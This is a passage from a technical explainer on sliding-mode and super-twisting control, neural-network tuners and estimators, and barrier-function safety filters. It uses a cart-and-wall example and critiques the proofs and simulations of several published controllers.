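u = −λv − k₁·√|s|·sign(s) + w, dw/dt = −k₂·sign(s).

The square-root term brings s to zero quickly, because its slope gets steeper as s gets smaller. But the term is zero at s = 0, so it cannot hold s there against the disturbance d. The term w supplies the missing force by changing until it equals −d, and after a finite time s and ds/dt are both zero. The commanded force is continuous because the switching happens inside the integral.

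The proof needs a bound L on how fast the push changes, in newtons per second. Seeber and Andritsch (2024), in *Proper Implicit Discretization of the Super-Twisting Controller*, prove that their digital version works if

k₂ > L and k₁ > √(k₂ + L).

Martínez-Fuentes and colleagues quote a stricter sufficient condition on k₁, k₁ > √(8(k₂ + L)), and the same condition on k₂. Shtessel's rule of thumb, k₁ = 1.5√L and k₂ = 1.1L, meets the first pair of conditions but not the stricter one on k₁. For a push of 0.5·sin(2t), L is 1 N/s, so the rule gives k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1.1.

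A jump in the push breaks the condition, because the push's rate of change is briefly infinite. If a 0.5 N push starts abruptly while the cart rests at the target, s rises to about 0.033 m/s before w catches up. With λ = 2, the cart then moves less than 17 mm towards the wall. The jump would not affect the plain switching law, which needs only a bound on the size of the push. *Barrier function-Based Variable Gain Super-Twisting Controller* (2019) presents a version that does not require the designer to know L and varies the gains to bring s into a chosen band.

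Saturation is a particular problem for this controller because w keeps growing while the motor is already at its limit. This is called windup, and it can cause a large overshoot. Seeber and Andritsch correct w whenever the motor saturates. For a plant with ds/dt = u + d, let U be the largest force, W the largest push and T the time between control updates. They require U > W + k₂T, k₂ > L and

k₁ > √(2k₂(U + W)/(U − W − k₂T)).

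With U = 2, W = 0.5, k₂ = 1.1 and updates every millisecond, k₁ must exceed 1.92, compared with 1.45 without saturation. As the push approaches the motor's limit, the required k₁ grows without bound. On the cart, the λv term also uses some of the force, so less than 2 N is available.

Seeber and Andritsch also prove that no controller that updates every T seconds can guarantee a worst-case error in s below LT², and that their controller achieves this bound. A comparable first-order controller guarantees only a bound of WT. With L = 1, W = 0.5 and T = 1 ms, the bounds are 0.000001 m/s for their controller and 0.0005 m/s for the first-order one.

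Actuator lag still makes a super-twisting controller chatter. In the approximation that Martínez-Fuentes and colleagues use, its oscillation grows with the square of the lag, while the plain switching law's grows in proportion to the lag. Super-twisting therefore oscillates less than plain switching with fast actuators and more with slow ones. For ds/dt = u + d, with the gains above and a plain switching term of 0.6 N, the two oscillations are equal when each motor lag is about 0.06 s.

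### What the guarantee depends on

The basic guarantee assumes a matched disturbance, a known bound on it, enough force, a fast actuator and controller, and an accurate velocity measurement. The cart shows what happens when each assumption fails.

A matched disturbance, such as a push on the cart, enters the plant where the control force does, so the force can cancel it. If the track drifts towards the wall at 0.05 m/s and the velocity sensor measures speed relative to the track, the drift is an unmatched disturbance. Then dx/dt = v + 0.05, and even with s held at zero, the cart settles at x = 0.05/λ, which is 25 mm past the target with λ = 2 and at the wall with λ = 1. Imahe (2017), in *Classic Sliding Mode Control From First Principles*, derives the method step by step and shows why unmatched disturbances remain. *Sliding Mode Control for Systems with Mismatched Time-Varying Uncertainties*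 (2021) describes a common remedy, which adds the accumulated error to the sliding variable. This removes the offset if the disturbance is constant, but it can cause overshoot, which moves the cart towards the wall.

If the push exceeds its assumed bound, the range of safe λ shrinks. With λ = 3, a cart under a 0.5 N push never passes the target, but a steady push of 1.5 N would take it to 0.080 m. The bound must also cover errors in the model. If the cart is 25% heavier than the designer thinks, it slides at once only for λ up to 2.8, instead of 3.12.

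Too little motor force has a similar effect. If the motor can deliver only 1 N, a cart with λ = 3 overshoots by 37 mm under the 0.5 N push, and the largest λ that keeps the cart off the wall falls from 6.44 to 3.15. No control law can hold the cart against a steady push stronger than the motor's maximum force.

Slow updates, like actuator lag, let s drift past zero before the force changes. On the sliding line, s can change by up to 4 m/s², with 2 from the motor, 0.5 from the push and 1.5 from λv. If the controller updates every 10 ms, s can reach 0.04 m/s, and with λ = 2 the bound on x is 20 mm. If it updates every 25 ms, the bound is 50 mm, which is the distance to the wall.

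An error in the measured velocity shifts the line that the controller follows. If the sensor reads 0.05 m/s too low, the controller holds v + λx at 0.05 instead of zero, and with λ = 2 the cart settles 25 mm past the target. Many machines measure only position and have to estimate velocity from it. Levant gives a limit for any estimator that is exact when there is no noise. If the position error can be as large as ε and the acceleration as large as a, the worst-case velocity error is at least 2√(aε). The cart can accelerate at 2.5 m/s², so with a position sensor accurate to 1 mm, the worst-case velocity error is at least 0.1 m/s. With λ = 2, the bound on x is then at least 0.1/2 = 0.05 m, which is the distance to the wall.

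## Neural networks that tune or assist a sliding-mode controller

A sliding-mode controller has few parameters to tune, and its guarantee depends on a known bound on the disturbance. A neural network can tune those parameters, estimate the disturbance so that the switching term has less to cancel, or issue the main command and leave the switching term to correct its errors. How much of the guarantee still holds depends mostly on what the proof has to assume about the network.

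### Changing λ during a run

A network could compute λ from the cart's position and velocity. Engineers could train it in simulation to shorten the settling time. The force law would remain u = −2·sign(s), so the network would affect the motor only through s.

With a fixed λ, the sliding variable s = v + λx changes at the rate λv + u + d. If λ changes during the run, the product rule adds a term:

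ds/dt = λv + x·dλ/dt + u + d.

The reaching condition becomes

2 > 0.5 + λ|v| + |dλ/dt|·|x|.

While the cart slides, |v| = λ|x|, so the condition limits the rate to

|dλ/dt| < 1.5/|x| − λ².

This limit is tightest when the cart first reaches the sliding line, because |x| is largest then. The table gives the limits for the standard start under the worst push.

| λ (per second) | Distance from target when s first reaches zero | λv at that moment | Limit on the rate of λ (per second, each second) |
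|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 m | 0.19 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.175 m | 0.70 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.166 m | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.156 m | 1.41 | 0.6 |
| 3.12 | 0.154 m | 1.50 | 0 |

A designer can therefore put two limits between the network and the controller. One clips λ to the range from 2 to 3, and the other lets it change by at most 0.6 per second each second, or 0.0006 per update at 1,000 updates a second. From the standard start, the cart then begins sliding as soon as it reaches the line and stays on the line under any push up to 0.5 N. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the training went wrong or never took place.

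The cart stays off the wall even if λ changes at any speed, as long as λ stays between 2 and 3. Whenever the cart approaches the target faster than 3|x|, s is positive for every λ in that range, so the motor brakes at full force. Following the line v = −3x requires a deceleration of 3v, which is at most 1.41 m/s², less than the 1.5 m/s² of braking available. The cart therefore can't cross that line and never passes the target. The rate limit is needed to preserve the sliding motion, and so the exact cancellation of the push.

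The rate limit is also stricter than necessary for increases in λ, since the cart needs harder braking when λ falls on the way in and less when it rises. If λ stays at 3 until the cart reaches the line and then rises by 4.5 per second each second, the cart still slides under every allowed push. Without a push, it settles within 1 cm in 0.84 s, compared with 1.09 s for the best fixed λ in the safe range. A learned tuner could therefore improve performance somewhat without giving up the proof.

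### The switching gain and the boundary layer

Letting a network tune the switching gain ρ is easier, because ρ doesn't appear in s and changing it adds no term to the derivative of s. The designer only has to keep ρ between a floor of 0.5 + λ|v| and the motor's limit of 2 N. With λ = 2 and the worst push, the floor falls from 1.2 N when the cart reaches the line to 0.5 N at the target. A network that keeps ρ just above the floor reduces chattering, and the proof that the cart reaches the line still holds.

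Without the floor, training to reduce chattering would favour a low ρ, as long as strong pushes were rare in the training runs.

A network can also set the half-width of the boundary layer. With λ = 2, the half-width must stay below 0.1 m/s, as before. At the layer's edge, s falls at a rate of at least 1.5 − λ|v|, so the half-width must not shrink faster than that, or s can end up outside the layer.

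*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) cites two earlier studies of this general kind. In one, the controller narrows the boundary layer by estimating the size of the uncertainty during operation. In the other, the controller learns the shape of the law that brings s to zero, and the researchers validated this method on a real quadrotor.

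### Learned gains on real machines

Yildiz, Sabanovic and Abidi, in *Sliding Mode Neuro Controller*, tested a related tuner on hardware. Their network has one layer. It takes the tracking error e and its rate ė and outputs the control

u = w₁e + w₂ė + w₀.

The weights w₁ and w₂ act as the gains of a spring and a damper, and w₀, the bias, can cancel a steady push. The sliding variable is s = ė + Ce. The controller trains itself as it runs, by gradient descent on

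E = ½(ds/dt + Ds)²,

which is zero when s decays at the rate D. If g combines the learning rate with the known motor gain, the updates are

dw₁/dt = g(ds/dt + Ds)e, dw₂/dt = g(ds/dt + Ds)ė, dw₀/dt = g(ds/dt + Ds).

E is a quadratic function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The stability proof uses E as the Lyapunov function but differentiates E only with respect to the weights. E also changes as the machine moves, the reference advances and the disturbance varies, so the proof is convincing only if the weights adapt much faster than everything else.

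The update for the bias can be integrated by hand. Apart from a constant,

w₀ = g[(C + D)e + ė + CD∫e dt],

which is a PID controller with fixed gains. Yildiz and colleagues used C = 10 and D = 200 on a belt-driven positioning system, with 10,000 updates a second. The bias there appears to have done most of the work. It covers about the same range as the whole motor current in their plots, while w₁ stays below 0.001. The tracking error was of the order of a millimetre on a move of about 0.3 m. On a second rig, two piezoelectric actuators pressed against a force sensor, and the position error was around 0.02 micrometres on a 1-micrometre move. Neither experiment included another controller for comparison.

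Yildiz and colleagues set no limit on the gains or their rates of change. If something keeps the error oscillating, ds/dt + Ds is positively correlated with ė, so w₂ keeps growing unless projection stops it. The same mechanism drove the gain upwards in the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues. The experiments were too short to show whether this would happen on these machines.

### How a network learns a disturbance

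A network can also estimate the push so that the switching only has to cancel what the estimate misses. A smaller switching gain would then be enough, which would reduce chattering. On the cart with integral sliding mode, the law becomes

u = u₀ − d̂ − ρ·sign(z),

where d̂ is the estimate and z is the difference between the actual velocity and the velocity that u₀ alone would produce. Suppose the network is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, d̂ = w·φ. Suppose also that some ideal weights w* would reproduce the push with a leftover error ε. Then

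dz/dt = (w* − w)·φ + ε − ρ·sign(z).

Nobody knows w*, so, as in the Rohrs example, one chooses the update to make the unknown part cancel in a Lyapunov function,

V = ½z² + |w* − w|²/(2Γ),

where Γ is the learning rate. With the update

dw/dt = Γzφ,

the terms containing w* − w cancel, and

dV/dt = εz − ρ|z| ≤ −(ρ − |ε|)|z|.

If ρ exceeds the leftover error, V never rises, so both z and the weights stay bounded. But the weight error cancels out of dV/dt, so it need not shrink. Learning also stops whenever z is zero.

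For example, if the push is a constant 0.5 N and the network is a single number that starts at zero, the correct value for that number is 0.5. With ρ = 0.6 N, the switching cancels the whole push from the start. z never leaves zero, and the estimate stays at zero.

With ρ = 0.3 N and Γ = 100, the switching is too weak at first. z rises to 0.02 m/s and returns to zero after 0.31 s, by which time the estimate has reached 0.4. The switching can cancel the remaining error of 0.1 N, so z stays at zero and the estimate stays at 0.4.

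An incorrect estimate worsens control when conditions change. If the push reverses to −0.5 N, the estimate of 0.4 N leaves an error of 0.9 N, and z swings to 0.06 m/s. Even if the designer uses projection to limit the estimate to ±0.5 N, the error can reach 1 N. Keeping z at zero whatever the network has learned would then require a switching gain above 1 N, twice what the cart needs without a network. To justify a smaller gain, the designer needs evidence that the estimate is accurate.

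### Deep networks with integral sliding mode

Vacchini, Sacchi and colleagues (2023), in *Design of a Deep Neural Network-Based Integral Sliding Mode Control*, extend this approach to plants whose equations are entirely unknown. They write the plant as

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u + h,

where x is the whole state, f describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes the effect of the control, and h is the disturbance. One deep network estimates f and another estimates B. Both take the state as input and learn while the plant runs. The controller uses the estimates to compute the ordinary command u₀ and to build the integral sliding variable.

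The output of a deep network depends nonlinearly on its inner weights, so the update replaces φ with the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, scaled by how strongly that output affects the sliding variable. Projection keeps the size of each layer's weights within a chosen bound. These derivatives give only a linear approximation, so the switching gain has to cover the remaining error.

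The theorem requires a switching gain large enough to cover this remainder, as well as the approximation error of the ideal networks and the disturbance, and it assumes that the designer knows a bound on all three. That is a strong assumption when the plant's equations are unknown, because nobody can measure how closely the best possible network would match f without knowing f. The approximation also holds only within a fixed region of states, and the theorem assumes that the plant stays there. Vacchini and colleagues leave open whether the weights converge to their ideal values.

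They tested the method only in simulation, on two connected water tanks and on a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a nonlinear spring. The tank networks have 4,680 weights in total. The water reached the desired levels, but the sliding variable left zero for a while as the weights adapted, much as z does on the cart. The theorem allows this because its Lyapunov function includes the weight errors, so the sliding variable can grow while those errors shrink. The same inequality shows that the variable returns towards zero, but the theorem's claim that it gets there in a finite time needs a further argument.

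For the tanks, the paper bounds the disturbance at 0.6 and the sum of the disturbance and the error in estimating f at 3.6, which leaves 3.0 for the network's error. But with the tank dimensions given, f never exceeds about 0.11 for water levels up to 1 m, so the allowance for the network's error is more than 25 times the largest value of f. Estimating f as zero would have justified a much smaller allowance. The researchers had hoped that deeper networks would reduce the switching gain, but this example doesn't show that they do.

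The oscillator is a better case for the method. At its starting point f is about −23, and the paper bounds the network's error at only 1.15. If that bound is right, the network greatly reduces the switching force needed, but the paper doesn't derive the bound. It compares the method only with a controller that uses an exact model of the plant.

### A robot arm with super-twisting control

Super-twisting control already avoids a discontinuous force, and several researchers have added networks to it. Ma, Jing and colleagues (2026) simulate a six-joint industrial arm in *Trajectory-tracking control of the UR10 manipulator*. Their network uses 120 radial basis functions, each of which responds most strongly near one combination of joint positions and speeds. A weighted sum of these responses estimates the torque the arm's model leaves out. The weights follow the update derived for the cart, and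 projection keeps their overall size below 200.

The simulated arm had heavier links than the model, joint friction, and an oscillating disturbance of 0.5 N·m. The researchers compared three controllers over a ten-second move. Their score adds up each joint's error, weighted by time so later errors count more.

| Controller | Total score (lower is better) | Final error, joint 4 | Final error, joint 5 |
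|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 33,517 | 0.711 rad | 0.816 rad |
| Conventional sliding mode | 670 | 0.0011 rad | 0.0077 rad |
| Network with super-twisting | 93 | 0.0005 rad | 0.0017 rad |

Ma and colleagues credit much of the improvement over conventional sliding mode to the network. But the best controller adds both super-twisting and a network, and no run used super-twisting without a network. The weights suggest the network did little. Their overall size settled at 0.12, which limits the network's total output to about 1.3 N·m, while the torque at joint 2 peaked at 62 N·m. With the network alone, their overall size grew to 5.72. Once the super-twisting term holds s near zero, the weight update has little error left to learn from, as on the cart.

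Mehra, Shah and Mehta (2025) compared a sliding-mode controller combined with a neural network to plain super-twisting, on a two-joint arm with flexible joints. They report less chattering and lower control energy with the network, so adding one may well help in some cases.

The proof for the UR10 arm has a more serious gap. It requires the super-twisting gains to exceed values that depend on L, a bound on the total disturbance, including the network's error. The paper calls L an unknown constant. Its formula allows L to exceed 2,000 when the weights are at their limit of 200, but the gains in the simulation cover an L of at most 18 on the first three joints and 136 on the last.

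Even a known L would not be enough, because super-twisting needs a bound on how fast the disturbance changes, and this L bounds only its size. The proof is also wrong that the controller's integral term goes to zero. Under a steady disturbance, that term has to settle at the value that cancels the disturbance.

The researchers varied the weight limit from 50 to 400 and got the same tracking error each time, as expected if the weights never came near these limits. The simulated arm tracked well, but the tests didn't check the condition the theorem depends on.

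### What "ultimately bounded" promises

Papers on learned controllers often claim that the error is "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning that it eventually comes within a fixed radius of zero and stays there. The time this takes may depend on the size of the initial error but not on the starting time. The definition doesn't limit the error before then or require the radius to be small.

The cart with k = 4 and c = 4 has this property under any push up to 0.5 N, but the radius is 0.125 m, well past the wall. To use such a result as a safety guarantee, an engineer would need a numerical value for the radius and a separate bound on how far the cart travels before it settles.

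da Silva Lima and Bessa (2026), in *Learning-Based Control of a Single-DOF Aero System*, give a clear derivation of such a bound. Their plant is a simulated model of a laboratory rig, a beam with two rotors that tilts about one axis. The controller cancels the modelled forces and commands the desired motion directly, a method known as feedback linearisation. A network takes the actual and desired angles and their rates, and outputs an estimate d̂ of everything the model gets wrong. There is no switching. The only part taken from sliding mode is the error variable s, which combines the angle error and its rate as it does on the cart. It obeys

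ds/dt = −λs + (d − d̂).

If the estimation error d − d̂ never exceeds ε in size, then ½s² falls whenever |s| is greater than ε/λ. So s ends up within ε/λ of zero, and the angle error within ε/λ².

The paper never gives a number for ε, but the network's output can be anything between −10 and 10, so ε is at least 10 if the proof assumes nothing about how good the estimate is. With λ = 3, the guaranteed bound on the angle error is then at least 10/9, or about 1.1 rad. The beam's target swings only 0.79 rad to either side of level, so a beam that stayed level the whole time would have an error smaller than that bound.

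With the paper's parameters, following the target exactly requires an estimate of at most about 0.84, so a tighter limit of ±1 on the network's output would have been enough. It would have cut the network's share of the guaranteed error bound from 1.1 rad to 0.11 rad. A full bound would also have to include d, which depends partly on the motor voltage and therefore on the controller's commands.

In simulation, the controller tracked its target far more closely than guaranteed. da Silva Lima and Bessa trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalises |s|, and tested it in 100 simulated runs from random starting states. On average, the controller with the network tracked the target more closely than feedback linearisation alone, using similar voltages. It also tracked well in another 100 runs with a disturbance not used in training. The network has no memory and doesn't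 measure the disturbance, so it can react only after an error has appeared. To that extent, it acts as extra feedback rather than as an estimator.

### A learned command with a sliding-mode correction

A reinforcement-learning policy can also supply the main command, with sliding mode correcting it. There are two ways to do this on the cart, and they provide different guarantees.

One way treats the policy's force as part of the disturbance:

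u = u_policy − ρ·sign(s).

If the policy can apply up to *a* newtons, ρ must exceed 0.5 + λ|v| + *a*, and ρ + *a* must be at most 2 to stay within the motor limit. With λ = 2 and the worst push, the policy can apply just under 0.4 N when the cart reaches the sliding line. With this limit, the cart slides to the target and stays off the wall whatever the policy does.

The other way uses integral sliding mode, with the policy's force as u₀. The switching gain is again 0.6 N, which leaves 1.4 N for the policy. The cart then moves exactly as it would on the model without a push, so a policy that drives it into the wall on the model does the same on the real track. The switching makes tests on the model reliable, but the policy still has to avoid the wall in those tests.

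The F-18 controller of Sayyed and Sinha treats the difference between the learned command and an ideal one as a disturbance. Its task is to recover a simulated fighter from a spin. The policy receives the airspeed, the aerodynamic and bank angles, the rotation rates, the flight-path angle and the three target angles. It outputs commands for the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The researchers trained it in simulation with PPO, for 120 million time steps. The total command is

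u = u_policy + ζ·u_SMC,

where u_SMC is the sliding-mode command and ζ sets how much of it reaches the aircraft.

The stability theorem requires

ζε > δ̄ + d̄.

In this condition, ε is the constant part of the switching gain, d̄ bounds the outside disturbance, and δ̄ bounds the effect of the policy's error. The paper obtains δ̄ by adding the largest possible learned command to the largest ideal one and multiplying the sum by the greatest effect the controls can have. This bound is safe but large, and the paper never computes its value. The paper also describes ε as a "small positive value", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that ε exceed δ̄. The controls have hard limits, but the equation in the theorem leaves them out.

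In the spin-recovery comparison, ζ is 1 when the error in any of the three controlled angles exceeds 0.05 rad and 0 when the errors are smaller, with a gap between the on and off thresholds to prevent rapid switching. When ζ is 0, the left side of the condition is zero, so the condition can't hold. Sayyed and Sinha argue from simulation results that the policy's error stays within its bound in that region. Even if it does, the theorem doesn't cover a controller without its sliding-mode part. At most, it could show that the sliding-mode part brings the aircraft back whenever the errors grow too large, which would be useful if the gain were known to be sufficient.

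If ε is too small, the design still gives a weaker bound. The switching gain also has a part K√|s|, which grows with s, and with ζ = 1 it eventually brings |s| within

((δ̄ + d̄ − ε)/K)².

This is an ultimate bound in the sense above. An engineer who knew the four numbers could compare the bound with a limit on the aircraft's attitude, but the paper gives no value for the bound.

All the evidence for the combined controller comes from simulation. In 1,000 runs from random starting conditions, with a target angle of attack of 20 degrees, the final error was mostly within half a degree and averaged −0.21 degrees. The runs varied the starting state but not the aircraft model, and covered only the combined controller.

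In a separate test, Sayyed and Sinha let the aircraft spin for 30 seconds and then compared three controllers. The policy alone recovered fastest but moved the control surfaces rapidly back and forth. Sliding mode alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer to reach the desired angle of attack. The combined controller was almost as fast as the policy, with much smoother commands. But its commands also passed through a filter that the policy alone did not have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding mode. All the results for the fully trained policy come from a single training run.

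The sliding-mode correction had a clearer effect on an earlier version of the policy, trained for only 10 million steps. On its own, this version overshot the target angle and left the aircraft yawing for a long time. Adding the correction reduced the overshoot and stopped the rotation. This suggests that the correction can make up for a poorly trained policy, at least in the cases tested.

For a spinning aircraft, the critical limit is often the height available for recovery. The controller regulates the attitude and rotation rates and leaves airspeed and flight path to settle by themselves. Even a bound on the final attitude error would therefore not limit how much height the aircraft loses before it recovers.

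## Building the limit into the controller

A controller that only regulates an error can violate a limit on something else, such as an aircraft's height or the distance to a wall. The designer can make the limit a condition that every command must meet. Unlike a penalty, this condition can't be traded for better performance, so training can optimise freely among the commands that meet it.

### The barrier condition

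Let h be a barrier function, positive in the safe region and zero on its edge, and suppose the controller always picks a command that keeps

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. Then h can fall no faster than a decaying exponential:

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts above zero, it stays above zero, so the plant never reaches the edge of the safe region. This makes the region an invariant set. A Lyapunov function must always decrease, which forces the plant towards its target. The barrier condition only limits how fast h can decrease, so the plant can still move around inside the region.

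The obvious choice of h for the cart, the distance to the wall (h = 0.05 − x), is not enough to keep it safe. The rate of change of h is −v, which doesn't contain the force, because the force changes position only through velocity. A cart 1 mm from the wall and moving towards it at 0.3 m/s has a positive h, but no force the motor can produce will prevent the collision.

A usable h has to subtract the distance the cart needs to stop. With the 1.5 N of braking that the worst push leaves, that distance is v²/3 metres, so the cart is safe as long as v²/3 ≤ 0.05 − x. For a cart moving towards the wall, the barrier function is

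h = 0.05 − x − v²/3.

(For a cart at rest or moving away, h is just the distance, and the condition holds whatever the force.) Differentiating h and assuming the worst push turns the barrier condition into a limit on the force:

u ≤ 1.5αh/v − 2.

On the edge of the safe region, where h = 0, the limit is −2 N, which is full braking. Everywhere else in the region it is higher, so the motor can always meet it. If a designer forgot the push and subtracted only v²/4, the condition would require −2.5 N on the edge, which is more braking than the motor can produce.

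Working out a stopping distance is harder for an aircraft or a robot arm. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) uses a general method that applies the barrier condition repeatedly until the command appears. On the cart, the first application gives a speed limit, v ≤ α₁(0.05 − x), and the second restricts the motor command to keep the cart within that limit. The line v = α₁(0.05 − x) is the earlier sliding line, moved so that it ends at the wall. The motor can hold the cart to this line only while α₁v is at most 1.5, so with 0.25 m to go, α₁ can't exceed 2.45. The table compares the speeds the two methods allow when α₁ = 2.4.

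| Distance to the wall | Speed allowed by stopping distance | Speed allowed by the general recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.87 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.55 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 0.05 m (at the target) | 0.39 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

Both keep the cart from hitting the wall, but the general recipe rules out many safe speeds. Xiao and colleagues say that robots may likewise stay much further from obstacles than they need to.

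### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between a controller and the actuators. At each update it takes the proposed command u_p and solves a small optimisation:

minimise |u − u_p|² subject to the barrier condition and the actuator limits.

If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. For the cart, the solution is a formula. The filter applies the proposed force or 1.5αh/v − 2, whichever is smaller.

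With the gains that give the lowest J, k = 10 and c = 4.47, a pushed cart hits the wall unless the filter is on. Without a push, the filter never intervenes as long as α is above about 2.6 per second, so J stays at 0.0179. The safe gains, k = 20 and c = 10, give a J 6% higher. The filter therefore protects the cart in the rare bad run without worsening its performance in ordinary ones. But under a steady 0.5 N push, the spring balances the push exactly at the wall, so the filtered cart creeps up to it. A sensible designer would set the limit a few millimetres short of the wall.

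A small α makes the filter cautious. At the start h is 0.25, and at rest on the target it is 0.05. This fivefold drop takes at least 1.6/α seconds, which is 1.6 s for α = 1 and 16 s for α = 0.1. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, where a simulated robot steered between three obstacles. A standard filter with α = 0.1 kept the robot from reaching its goal in a ten-second run, but the robot got there when α was 10.

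The cart's filter needs values for the mass, the motor's strength, the largest possible push, and the current position and velocity. Errors in any of these reduce the margin. If the sensor reads 0.30 m/s when the cart is moving at 0.35 m/s, the cart needs 41 mm to stop instead of 30 mm.

### Where filters fail

The optimisation has no solution if the plant is already outside the safe region. The cart that no choice of λ could save, at x = −0.05 m and 0.6 m/s, has h = −0.02, and the condition requires more braking than the motor can provide. Full braking is then the best option, and without a push it still stops the cart 10 mm short of the wall. The designer has to decide in advance what the filter should do in such cases.

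Two limits can also conflict. If a second cart is closing in from behind, avoiding it may require acceleration while the wall requires braking. Even when some command always satisfies both limits, the quadratic program's solution can jump as the state changes. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, remove the jumps by minimising a different function, which grows without bound as the command nears the edge of any constraint. The resulting control law is smooth wherever some command strictly satisfies all the constraints. Computing it takes time, so they train a network to approximate it, but the approximation may violate the constraints and then needs a further correction.

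A filter can stall the plant because it optimises only for the present moment. If a robot heads straight for the middle of a round obstacle, the nearest safe command is to slow down and eventually stop. Nothing in the optimisation makes the robot go around. Zhao and colleagues report that, in their simulations, a network with a filter added afterwards got stuck more often than one trained with the constraint built in, but they give no counts.

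A filter can also hide a bad policy. Suppose a broken network always outputs +2 N, which pushes the cart straight at the wall. The filter stops the cart from ever hitting the wall, so the network gets a perfect score on a test that only counts collisions. The test should also record how often the filter intervenes and by how much. Otherwise the fault may go unnoticed until the filter's model turns out to be wrong.

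### Barrier Lyapunov functions for robot arms

A designer can put the limit into the control law itself by using a Lyapunov function that becomes infinite at the limit. For the cart, take

V = ½v² + ½κ ln(b²/(b² − x²)), u = −κx/(b² − x²) − cv.

The logarithm replaces the energy of the spring. Without a push, dV/dt = −cv², as with an ordinary spring and damper, so V never rises. Since V would be infinite at x = b, the cart can't reach that point. The spring stiffens as the cart approaches the limit. With b = 0.05 and κ = 0.025, its stiffness at the target is 10 N/m, but a steady 0.5 N push moves the resting point only 31 mm from the target, instead of 50 mm with the ordinary spring.

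The spring force grows without bound, but the motor can supply only 2 N. The spring force exceeds that from 44 mm onwards, so a cart arriving too fast still hits the wall. The cart also has to start within 0.05 m of the target, because V is undefined further out. This rules out the standard start at −0.2 m.

Robot arms often start outside their error limits too, so researchers have developed versions in which the limit takes effect only after a set time. Rahimi Nohooji, Zaraki and Voos (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Neuroadaptive Control of Robotic Manipulators under Deferred Constraints*, multiply the error by a factor

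γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)³,

which rises from 0 to 1 over T seconds and then stays at 1. The barrier applies to the product. At the start the product is zero, whatever the error, so V is finite.

Until time T, the guarantee limits the error only to b/γ, which is looser than b. With b = 0.05 m and T = 2 s, the cart could be 86 mm past the target after half a second and 57 mm past it after one second, both beyond the wall. Deferring the limit doesn't make sense for a wall, though it does for a tracking tolerance, which the arm may exceed briefly without harm.

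Rahimi Nohooji and colleagues simulated a two-link arm whose joints started 0.6 and 0.8 rad off target, with error limits of about 0.5 rad. One network estimated the future cost and another supplied part of the torque. The errors stayed within their limits from two seconds onwards. The method requires only the general form of the arm's equations and a bounded disturbance, not a detailed model. But the theory doesn't bound the torque, which can become arbitrarily large when an error is near its limit.

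*Improved Sliding Mode Control for a Robotic Manipulator With Input Deadzone and Deferred Constraint* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) puts the barrier inside the sliding variable, s. Many earlier designs put a barrier on s, which limits the tracking error only indirectly. Here s contains the logarithm of the error, so the limit applies to the error itself. The researchers tested the method on two joints of a real KINOVA arm, which started 0.7 and 0.5 rad from their moving targets. Both joints caught up with their targets, and the researchers report that the errors met their limits after the set time. The controller uses a rough value for the arm's inertia and learns the rest. To make the torques smoother, it brings the error only into a small region around zero.

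### A sliding-mode controller with a safeguard

Batmani and Davoodi (2024), in *Safe Sliding Mode Controllers for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, leave an existing sliding-mode controller unchanged and add a correction when the plant gets close to the unsafe region. This correction can conflict with the sliding-mode proof, which requires s² to fall, because avoiding an obstacle can mean moving away from the sliding surface s = 0 for a while.

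They deal with this by adding an artificial state, z, which works like an energy reserve. The proof uses the sum

½s² + ½c_z|z|.

This total always falls, but s² can rise temporarily if |z| falls faster. Going around an obstacle therefore uses up some of the reserve. Once the plant is past the obstacle, s returns to zero in finite time, as in ordinary sliding mode.

The method adds seven parameters to the original controller. Two of them, c_z and λ, set how quickly the reserve drains, and a third sets its starting value. Three more determine how z enters the barrier condition. The last sets how close the plant must come to the unsafe region before the correction switches on. Switching on early interferes more than necessary, but switching on late may require a very large command.

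The designer must know bounds on the disturbance and on the error in the actuators' strength. The proof also assumes that safety and stability are compatible, and that the unsafe region is bounded. That last assumption holds for an obstacle on a factory floor but not for the space beyond the cart's wall, which extends indefinitely.

In simulation, a robot moved around a circular obstacle of radius 2 and reached its target, although its actuators were up to 50% stronger or weaker than the model assumed. The controller refilled the reserve whenever it ran low near the obstacle. The stability proof requires a total to fall, but each refill raises it, so the argument holds only if refills eventually stop. Batmani and Davoodi say the number of refills is finite, but the refill rule sets no maximum. The commands also chattered because the original controller still switches.

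### Networks with the constraint in the last layer

A filter added after training may undo much of what the network learned. Xiao and colleagues instead made the filter the last layer of the network, so that training takes its corrections into account. The layer solves the quadratic program, and the training algorithm differentiates through the solution. Earlier layers supply the proposed command and positive factors that multiply α, so the network can learn to relax the barrier far from danger and tighten it nearby.

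BarrierNet was trained to imitate other controllers. In one task, a simulated car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. BarrierNet took less than 0.01 s to compute a command, whereas the optimal controller took 30 s. In another task, a wheeled robot had to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 m. When the researchers enlarged the obstacle after training, an ordinary network drove the robot into it, but BarrierNet still avoided it because its constraint layer used the new radius.

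The guarantee requires exact equations of motion in which the command enters linearly. It also assumes that the layer acts continuously, but in practice it updates at intervals. When BarrierNet imitated the optimal car controller, which drives right at the 1.8-second limit, the gap sometimes dropped slightly below that limit.

The wheeled robot has a further problem because its barrier uses the two-stage recipe, so the speed limit depends on a factor that the network varies. The equivalent on the cart would be changing α₁ during the run, which adds a term to the derivative, as changing λ does in sliding mode. Xiao and colleagues set that term to zero, which makes the constraint slightly too loose when the factor falls.

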